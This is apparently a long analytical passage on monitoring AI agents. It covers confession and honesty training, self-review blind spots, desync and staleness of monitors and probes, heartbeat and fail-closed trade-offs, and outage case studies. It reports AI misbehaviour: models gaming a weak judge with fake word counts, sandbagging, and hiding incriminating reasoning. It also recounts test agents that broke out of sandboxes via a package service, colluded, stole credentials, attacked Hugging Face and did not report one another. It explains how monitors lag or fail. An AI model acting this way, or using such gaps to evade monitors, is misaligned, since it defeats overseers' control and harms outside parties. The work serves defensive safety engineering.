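*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should favour honesty even if the model can fool both the judge of its work and the judge of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge into accepting a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. The model might also have a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a false confession. But an honest confession only has to show how the model cheated, which is easy to explain and check. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time,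 confessing honestly earns more reward on average than lying.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at recognising bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure, even though the same weak judge scored its confessions.

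On a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have hidden about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that took "old branches" to include the shared server might therefore have nothing to confess, though it might list the phrase as ambiguous. The confession would also come too late unless the program requested it before running the command.

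### When self-reports fail

The argument for confessions depends on honest reports being easier to verify than dishonest ones, which is plausible when the model admits to something specific. But a LessWrong commenter points out in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* that a report that the work is fine is as hard to verify as the work itself. If the judge can't find a hidden flaw, it may reward a false report that nothing is wrong.

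*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) derives a similar condition for when training produces honesty and when it produces bluffing. Leaving out a correction for cases where the unverifiable answer is right, training favours honesty when:

p × r > b

Here *p* is how often a checker accepts the model's evidence, *r* is the reward for an honest answer that it accepts, and *b* is the reward for a bluff. In experiments on logic, coding and grade-school maths, no model trained above this threshold ended up bluffing all the time. The order of training also mattered. On one logic task, a model that began with generous rewards for honesty stayed at least 67% honest after the rewards fell, while the honesty of a model trained with the lower rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

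If training doesn't reward honest reporting, how often a model admits its failures can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which only slightly affected rounding, could move that share from 19% to 85%. Larger models also varied widely. An operator who relies on self-reports should therefore test them again after every round of training, even if the agent's other abilities haven't changed.

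Training for honesty in one area can carry over to others. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit when they had lied. Questioning these models then revealed their hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed detections or false alarms. The original models lied under the same questioning and scored 0. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better*, report that the trained models make more factual mistakes on questions like those used in training.

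In most of OpenAI's later tests, training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, but results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores badly to avoid some consequence. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the questions in the confession honestly and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

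A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought might notice such a problem. Barak and colleagues gave monitors either confessions or chains of thought and found the chains of thought more useful in many cases, though some of the tests weren't well suited to confessions. That advantage may shrink. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

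A confession could also draw on activations from the original task that never appear in the written reasoning. Barak and colleagues suggest that this might give the model special insight into its own actions, but they haven't yet measured the benefit. On the related task of describing their own tendencies, the strongest models in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) did no better than small ones, and their predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. A model may do better at reporting a recent action that is still in its context.

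### Errors a model can't see and errors it excuses

A model can miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. It can also have the knowledge but overlook or excuse the error because it is its own. Let *k* be the share of the agent's errors that its model couldn't recognise in any setting, and *e* the share of the others that it excuses. A model that reviews itself then misses:

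k + (1 − k) × e

A **fresh context** can reduce *e* but not *k*. If *k* is 10% and *e* is 50%, removing all the excuses cuts the miss rate from 55% to 10%. If *k* is 70% and *e* is 10%, the miss rate falls only from 73% to 70%.

Khullar and colleagues' results resemble the first case, because models often rated a bad action correctly once it appeared in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports a result closer to the second. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. It found 28% of them in the conversation that had produced the work and 27% in a fresh one. A second review in the original conversation found 23% and raised more false alarms than a fresh review. Because the errors were planted rather than the model's own decisions, it had less reason to excuse them. Song couldn't verify where some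 of the review records came from.

**Other weights** can reduce *k* if the second model has knowledge the first lacks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same work to models from other companies. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

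**Different training** on the same base model mainly reduces *e*. Tsui tested two models that share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. On grade-school maths, the Llama model had a blind spot of 97% and the DeepSeek model 13%. But Tsui tested each model on mistakes in its own answers, not in the other's. A reviewer trained this way could still lack knowledge that the base model never acquired. Confession training has a similar limit, since most of the remaining failures in OpenAI's tests came from mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

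Outside evidence can reveal errors that reflection alone would not. If an agent reads in the server's records that a colleague updated an "old" branch yesterday, its own model can recognise the problem as well as any other model could. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the main difficulty for four older open models was noticing errors while reasoning, and suggested leaving detection to an external monitor.

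An operator can estimate which cause matters more by collecting the agent's missed errors and showing them to the same model in a fresh conversation. The model had the knowledge to recognise any errors it now catches. For the rest, the operator can add evidence or try another model.

Even a reviewer that recognises a problem may decide that it doesn't matter. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of the responses that identified the simulator's flaw still chose the wrong design. Claude Code's check showed the same weakness when it recognised a danger but mistook a user's remark for consent. The check was a separate model reading a separate record, so different weights and a fresh context did not prevent this mistake.

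## What a separate monitor loses by being separate

A monitor that runs in a fresh conversation, on other weights or on another machine shares fewer faults with the system it watches. But it relies on messages to know what the system is doing, and these can arrive late, incomplete or out of step. The two can then fall out of sync, causing a missed stop or a false stop even though neither has broken down. Some of the most detailed records of this come from aerospace, where engineers built separate channels decades ago and then struggled to keep them synchronised.

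### The first Space Shuttle launch attempt

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same primary flight software, written by IBM, so if one failed, three could still vote. But a single bug could have brought down all four. In 1976, NASA therefore decided to give the fifth computer a backup program, which Rockwell wrote from the same requirements and in the same programming language. Garman, who was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) how this backup delayed the first launch.

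The backup had to be ready to take over, so it followed the flight by reading the data the primary computers fetched from the sensors and crew. NASA also wanted to keep errors in the primary software from reaching the backup, so if the primary computers fetched data at an unexpected time, the backup stopped reading all the data lines involved.

The backup gave each task a fixed time slot, while the primary software interrupted less important tasks whenever a more important one needed to run. IBM adapted the primary software so that nearly all its regular tasks ran on a common cycle that the backup could also follow. It left out a few tasks that didn't need to change.

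On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary computers, and NASA called off the launch. The fault had arisen 30 hours earlier, when technicians turned on the first primary computer:

1. The computer had to choose a start time that would line up its regular tasks with the vehicle's telemetry. For this it needed the current time.
2. Four computers reading their own clocks would get slightly different times. They instead used the first entry in a queue of upcoming tasks, which was the same on all of them and always slightly in the future. Only the first computer to start, whose queue should have been empty, could use its own clock.
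3. About two years before the flight, programmers had added a start-up routine that put an entry in the queue before this calculation. The computer now used that entry as the current time. The error was small and did no harm.
4. A year later, programmers lengthened a delay in the routine to fix an unrelated problem. The supposed current time was now further ahead, and there was a 1 in 67 chance that the chosen start time would seem to have passed already.
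5. When that happened, the operating system moved the start time to the next cycle, so nearly every task ran one cycle late.
6. The few tasks outside the common cycle ran on time. One of them collected commands from Mission Control, and it now ran one cycle earlier than the backup expected.
7. The backup treated these early fetches as errors and stopped reading two of the four main groups of data lines.

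The primary computers had worked perfectly throughout the countdown, so engineers at first assumed the fault was in the backup. Restarting the computers would almost certainly have cleared it, but those computers were helping to manage a fuelled vehicle on the launch pad. NASA restarted them that night and launched on the Sunday. IBM didn't find the full explanation until about eight hours after lift-off.

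The rule that cut off the backup was meant to protect its independence. A more tolerant rule would have let the backup synchronise, but might also have let it take in bad data from a primary computer that really was failing. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, because adding it had made the system more complex.

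A test laboratory had apparently run into the same fault about four months before the flight. A second try would nearly always have worked, so it was easy to blame the laboratory's equipment. Operators of AI monitors will face the same temptation whenever a restart clears a mismatch, so they should record each such mismatch as a failure and look for its cause.

### False failures on the AFTI/F-16

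NASA and the US Air Force and Navy tested the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter aircraft. Earlier digital flight control systems needed four computers to keep working after any two failures, and the designers hoped to achieve this with three. Each computer worked out commands for the control surfaces, and software compared the results to identify a failed computer. The three computers ran on unsynchronised clocks, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments.

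*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) reports that these comparisons found one real failure in flight, a pin that had slipped back in the wiring, and produced 15 false alarms. The computers themselves had no confirmed hardware failures in 175 hours of flight.

In the worst case, on flight 44, the three computers started a running calculation from slightly different air readings, and their commands drifted apart until each computer classed the other two as failed. The aircraft should then have switched to a simple analogue backup, but the software didn't handle two simultaneous failures, which the designers had considered impossible. The pilot couldn't reset the system and landed safely with one computer in control. Single channels had already been falsely classed as failed three times, and the programme had accepted the risk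 that several might fail together.

In another incident, a software switch changed position in one computer but not the others. Engineers made the computers vote on the position and tested the change extensively in simulation. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the failure warning came back because the program was still using the value from before the vote. The tests had missed this partly because they didn't include realistic sensor noise.

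Mackall concluded that running the computers without synchronizing them had made the system untestable, since nobody could try every possible timing difference between them. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, adds that most of the problems found in these flights were in the logic that managed the redundancy. The designers could have made the system tolerate larger differences between the computers, but it would then have taken longer to detect a real failure.

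Even so, Mackall did not consider separate backups a mistake. No digital failure activated the analogue backup, but the flight tests suggested that such aircraft need one, and that it should be more capable than the one they had.

### Two correct programs on either side of a threshold

Better clocks would have prevented many of the AFTI/F-16's false failures, but separately written programs can disagree even when they read the same input at the same moment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that this can happen when neither program has a fault.

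Suppose an aircraft should enter landing mode below 1,000 feet. Two programs calculate the altitude from the same sensor reading, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. One gets 999.99 feet and the other 1,000.01. Both results are accurate enough, but only the first program commands landing mode. A comparator that receives only their commands will report that one of them has failed. With three programs and two such thresholds, all three can give different answers.

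Rounding the altitude first doesn't help. Rounded to the nearest 10 feet, 994.9 becomes 990 and 995.1 becomes 1,000, so the programs can disagree around 995 feet instead. No rule can prevent these disagreements unless the programs communicate. A rule that always gave neighbouring numbers the same result would have to treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3 and so on, so it would give every number the same result and be useless.

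The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* explains that how long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. If they use only the latest input, they will agree again once the altitude has moved away from the threshold. If they store the flight mode but keep checking it, they will also recover, though more slowly. If one program marks a sensor as failed and stops using it from then on, the programs may never agree again, and the only practical option is to switch to a backup or a safe state.

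AI monitors that score an agent's behaviour have the same problem. With a stop threshold of 7, two good monitors could score the same session 6.9 and 7.1 and reach opposite verdicts. This does little harm if each command gets a new verdict, but more if one monitor marks the agent as compromised and blocks it for the rest of the session.

Brilliant and colleagues suggested that a program should signal when its value is close to a threshold, so that the voter can ignore its result. However, this leaves fewer programs to catch a real fault at that moment. An operator could similarly send scores between 6 and 8 to a person. Monitors would still disagree near 6 and 8, but this would usually lead to an unnecessary or skipped review, rather than one monitor allowing what the other blocks.

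### How a monitor loses track of an AI agent

A monitor that reads an agent's logs is always somewhat behind the agent. If the agent runs a command every 5 seconds and its log entries take 30 seconds to reach the monitor, the agent is about six commands ahead. The monitor may detect a wrongful deletion as soon as it reads the log entry and still be too late to prevent the deletion or the next few commands. A faster monitor wouldn't remove this delay, but making the agent wait for approval would.

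**Truncated context** is another cause. A small monitor may be unable to read a whole session, so the operator sends it only the latest part. The monitor then can't recognise a push as a violation if the user said "don't push" at the start, and it may block something the user gave permission for earlier. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the agent and its check can lose an instruction together, but with truncation only the monitor loses it. The operator can reduce the problem by always sending the user's messages in full and shortening the command output instead.

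The world can also change between the check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The monitor might confirm that nobody has touched a branch for two years and approve its deletion, but a colleague might add work to the branch before the agent deletes it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looked for such flaws in AI agents by finding tasks in which one step reads something and a later step assumes it hasn't changed.

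The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that *Mind the Gap* tested three defences together on 66 tasks: rewriting the prompt, watching for changes, and merging separate steps into one tool. They cut the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8%, so two-thirds remained.

Agents that use a web browser are vulnerable because a page can change while the model is deciding what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of any way to check a page and act on it in a single step. Checking again immediately before acting shortens the time between the check and the action but doesn't eliminate it.

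A separate monitor's review time adds to the delay before the agent acts, so a slow, careful review can approve an action after the situation has changed. Suppose other people change a shared file once an hour on average, at random times. If the monitor takes 10 seconds, there is about a 0.3% chance that the file changes before the agent acts. If the agent waits 30 minutes for a person to approve the action, the chance is about 39%.

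For a coding agent, the shared server could close this gap. The monitor would approve deleting a specific version of a branch, and the server would refuse to delete the branch if it had changed since. The server, which holds the branch, would check the version and delete the branch in one step.

### Whether a monitor inside the system can fall out of step

Desync can affect inline probes as well as separate monitors. An inline probe reads a model's activations as the model produces them, so its data is never old. But developers train the probe on one version of the model, and the same activations may mean something different in the next.

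Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or signs that the model would refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes again. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples.

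Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in probe performance in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops 57% of the time, and probes for refusals only 8%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different form.

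*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning reduced the probes' performance much more than quantisation did. On one model, training on only 256 examples of refusals lowered it by 8.1 points.

A probe can also go stale in a way that AUROC doesn't reveal. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones and AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the alarm threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then measured the rate after real updates to public models.

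In 10 of their 18 main tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in these 11 tests, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and keep the same spread, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause the worst case.

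Operators can repair this fairly easily if they know about it. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them, which brought the rate back to its target. Operators then have to protect the stored set from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

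A probe inside the model may misread its data after an update. A separate monitor that reads text avoids this problem, since an update doesn't change what English words or shell commands mean, but it may get its data late, while the probe gets its data on time. A company that retrains its own model can test its probe with every release. The risk is greater for a company that builds a probe for someone else's model and doesn't know when that model will change.

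An inline probe also stops reporting if the model's process hangs. From outside, it then looks the same as a probe that has found nothing wrong. A hung model can't issue new commands, but a script it started earlier may still be deleting files.

### How often a heartbeat causes a false stop

Engineers detect this kind of silence with a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Watchdog timers rely on heartbeats from the system they watch, and Butler notes that a watchdog can respond to silence by handing control to a backup instead of restarting the system. Heartbeats can also go the other way, from a separate AI monitor to the gateway that runs the agent's commands. If they stop, the gateway fails closed and halts the agent. A chip licence that expires unless someone renews it works on the same principle.

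Suppose the monitor sends one message a minute, or 525,600 a year, and the network loses 1 in 1,000 at random. If the gateway stops the agent after *k* losses in a row, the expected number of false stops is about:

false stops a year ≈ 525,600 × (1/1,000)^k

For *k* = 3 this gives about 0.0005 a year, or one false stop in roughly 1,900 years. But networks also have outages, in which every message is lost. The last column adds one ten-minute outage a year:

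| Stop after | Time from lost connection to stop | False stops a year, random losses only | With one ten-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed message | Up to 1 minute | 526 | 527 |
| 2 in a row | 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 in a row | 2 to 3 minutes | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 4 in a row | 3 to 4 minutes | 0.0000005 | 1.0 |

With a limit of three missed messages, the outage multiplies the number of false stops by about 2,000. Yet it accounts for only 10 of the roughly 536 messages lost in the year, so an operator who measured only the average loss rate would hardly notice it. Raising the limit to four makes almost no difference. To get through the outage without a stop, the gateway would have to wait for 11 missed messages, and the agent could then run unwatched for up to 11 minutes whenever the monitor really failed.

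Even in two or three minutes, a coding agent that runs one command every 5 seconds could run 24 to 36 commands before the gateway stopped it. A heartbeat is therefore a poor substitute for approving risky commands one at a time, where a lost connection blocks the next one immediately.

A heartbeat also shows only that the sender is running. The Shuttle's primary computers, for example, ran for 30 hours with their timing wrong. A more useful heartbeat would include the number of the last command the monitor has read. The gateway could then compare that number with the number of the last command the agent ran, and pause the agent if the monitor had fallen too far behind.

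### Failing closed compared with failing open

If the gateway fails open, the outage causes no false stop, but the agent runs unmonitored for ten minutes. Suppose the agent runs around the clock and attempts a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and that the monitor normally catches every one. The expected number of missed stops during the outage is then one-sixth of an hour divided by 1,000 hours, or 1/6,000 a year.

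On these figures, failing closed causes one false stop a year and prevents one missed stop every 6,000 years. It is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does at least 6,000 times as much harm as a false stop. That could be true of publishing a customer database, but probably not of deleting a branch that the server has a copy of. An agent that made dangerous mistakes once an hour would lower that threshold to 6 times.

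The calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to what the agent is doing. But an attacker who can cut the connection, or an agent that is working against its operators, can choose to act during an outage. If the gateway fails open, every dangerous command sent during the outage gets through. If it fails closed, the attacker can still halt the agent at will, but that is usually much less harmful.

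An operator can set different rules for different actions. During an outage, the gateway could let the agent read files and edit its own copy of the project, but hold any action the agent can't undo. Most of the work could continue, and the gateway would still fail closed for the commands that matter most. It would have to sort commands correctly without the monitor's help, so the list of permitted actions has to be short and simple.

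Stopping may also be unsafe in itself. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

The operator also needs a way to end a false stop. On one AFTI/F-16 flight, a pilot practising for an engine failure turned on the emergency power unit while the engine was running fast. One supply briefly reached 36 volts, and protective relays set to trip at 35 volts disconnected the flight control system from its normal power. With nothing drawing on it, that supply rose to 40 volts, which kept the relays open. The flight controls ran on batteries until the aircraft landed. An AI monitor could get stuck in a similar way if it stopped an agent mid-repair and then kept it stopped because the system was still broken.

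## What happens when monitor and system share infrastructure

Even a monitor with its own weights needs machines, networks and accounts, and a company often uses the same ones for everything it operates. Several large operators have published reports of outages in which a safeguard or repair tool failed because of the fault it was meant to help with. AI agents played no part in the Facebook, AWS and CrowdStrike outages, but AI monitors and stop orders depend on the same sort of equipment.

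### Facebook's repair tools

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook staff issued a command to check the available capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. The resulting outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its audit tool checks such commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one. Nothing in Facebook's account suggests that shared infrastructure caused the tool to fail, though it did cause damage afterwards.

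Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which turn web names into numerical addresses. If a site can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its servers to the rest of the internet, because its own connection is probably faulty. This works well when one connection breaks and other sites can take over. But when the backbone went down, every site stopped advertising at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working. The shutdown rule on Ariane 5 also suited a local fault but made a shared one worse.

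Engineers then couldn't reach the data centres remotely to fix the problem. Their normal route ran over the failed network, many of their repair tools needed DNS, and the out-of-band network, a second connection for emergencies, was down as well. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict security and tamper-resistant routers slowed them further.

The data centres and the tools for controlling them remotely relied on the same backbone network, so the outage left staff unable to act. If an AI agent had been misbehaving in one of those data centres, they could not have stopped it remotely. The outage would also have cut the agent off from the internet, but not necessarily from other machines in the data centre.

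Facebook still considers its strict security worth a slower recovery. Designers of a kill mechanism face the same choice, since security that keeps intruders away from the switch can also delay the operators. They also have to plan the restart. Power use at individual Facebook data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have caused new failures. Engineers managed the restart because they had practised taking whole regions offline, although they had never simulated losing the backbone.

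### Three independent copies at AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a longer outage in October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that keeps the service's DNS records up to date by applying a series of plans. For resilience, three copies of it run independently in separate groups of data centres in northern Virginia.

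Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it wrote its plan, another copy had applied a much newer one, so the old plan replaced the newer one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service. No copy could repair the record afterwards.

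The three copies ran on separate machines but wrote to the same record. The deciding step failed because the check was out of date when the program acted on it. The same kind of flaw occurs when someone approves a branch deletion just before a colleague adds new work to the branch.

AWS's engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes, but had to repair some of their own tools before they could finish restoring the service. Meanwhile, many customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their machines. Some couldn't sign in to manage machines in other regions either, so a company that had put its stop controls in another region might have been unable to use them.

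Customers had trouble contacting support too. The support system moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the support system to bypass the source of that data if it didn't respond, but not if it responded with wrong information. An AI monitor's heartbeat has the same weakness, because it shows that the monitor is responding but not that its output is correct.

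The outage also affected how AWS controls its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. Running virtual machines kept running, but AWS's systems could not change their state until their server had a new lease. AWS reports failed launches rather than failed shutdowns, but an AI agent on one of those machines would have kept working, and an order to shut down its machine might have had to wait.

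When DynamoDB came back, the program had to renew so many leases that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no procedure for this, and full renewal took another three hours. Any stop mechanism that relies on expiring permissions needs to handle a similar rush of renewals after an outage.

Later that morning, AWS's health checks caused false stops. They tested new machines before the machines' network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the tests. The system removed it from service, restored it when it passed, and then removed it again. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity from service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off the automatic response at 9:36.

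AWS is now limiting how much capacity a single load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across machines) can remove in this way. A similar limit on an AI monitor would be harder to justify, because hundreds of agents can misbehave at once.

### A monitor that crashed its hosts

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a host-based detector, runs partly in the Windows kernel. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it runs there so that it can follow programs and files across the whole machine, block malicious ones as they appear, and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine.

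On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules. One of them referred to a 21st piece of information about an event, but CrowdStrike's sensor supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing item, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected devices included computers at hospitals and airlines.

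The monitor and the system shared a runtime, so when the observing step failed, everything on the machine stopped, even though nobody had ordered a stop. If a monitor's failure also stops a coding agent, the monitor at least fails closed, meaning the agent can't keep running unmonitored. On a hospital computer, stopping everything can be much worse than a period without monitoring.

The validator that CrowdStrike used to check its own monitor shared a mistake with what it was checking. It compared new rules with a file that defined how many inputs the sensor would supply. The file wrongly gave the number as 21, so the validator approved the rules. Automated tests missed the problem because all 12 test cases accepted any value for the 21st input. The first rules CrowdStrike released also accepted any value for that input. The fault had been in the sensor since February, and running the new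 rules in a real sensor would have exposed it immediately.

CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules before release and sends it to a small group of machines first. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down before the company could halt the release. But the remaining customers wait longer for protection against new attacks, even though CrowdStrike sends out rules separately from the sensor's code to deliver that protection quickly.

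The CrowdStrike outage is a stronger argument against running a monitor where its crash takes down the system than against observing the system from inside. CrowdStrike is moving functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, but says the Windows ecosystem needs significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel component.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

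In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that may have been impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted. Agents misused this service to exchange messages, reach the internet and eventually attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the shorter OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe several earlier warnings:

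| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
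| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package service under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the package service | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

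The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI discovered the agents' connection to it only on 20 July, when responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. The alert that led to OpenAI's discovery was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's network, not the attack itself.

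Shared infrastructure, missing safeguards and a decision not to halt the test all contributed to the incident, but only the shared infrastructure is an argument for making the monitor independent of the system.

### What the agents and their safeguards shared

Many of the test workloads shared a single credential for the package service. The service was also part of the containment, since it let agents install software without contacting the internet directly. A weakness in the service could therefore affect every agent that used it.

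The service also linked agents that should have worked alone. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An operator who treated the agents as independent would have badly underestimated how many could misbehave at once.

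On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. The tool had raised its alarm more than two and a half hours earlier, and OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used the credentials against the tool. But if agents had obtained them before the alarm, they might have been able to interfere with it.

Shared infrastructure also made the incident harder to end. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate test, but they used material that earlier agents had left in the package service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

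OpenAI concluded that companies need several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and should expect models to attack those controls. It is adding one layer of network isolation around each high-risk sandbox and a separate one in the surrounding cluster of machines. This should prevent a single flaw from compromising both, unless they depend on the same service or the same mistaken assumption.

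### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the safety classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that it uses in its products. Its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these tests either.

After the incident, OpenAI ran Auto-review on some of the agents' sessions. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

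These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI also knew what to look for by then, and had used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting this sort of behaviour in its review of past sessions. Still, the claim about Auto-review seems plausible because many of the agents' actions were blatant.

A monitor that flags most of the dangerous actions is probably enough to raise an alarm, since one flag can bring in a person. It is less reassuring if it has to block the attack alone, because a single agent that gets through can share its discovery with hundreds of others.

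OpenAI hadn't turned these monitors on, so no shared fault disabled them. If anything, the retrospective tests support giving a monitor a close view of the agent. The security tool could detect scanning and odd account activity, but a monitor with access to the agents' reasoning could also have shown what they were trying to do. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

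OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report one another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting the company, and none did, including those that refused to take part in the attack.

### The decision not to stop

On 27 June, the observing step worked. The security tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board. People then decided to let the test continue. In a test of hacking ability, network scanning may well have looked like part of the exercise. Running the monitor on different weights or a separate network wouldn't have changed that decision.

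A halt on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. To prevent the attack, people would have had to understand what the message board meant as well as stop the test. But pausing an internal test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so even a modest suspicion would have justified a pause while they investigated.

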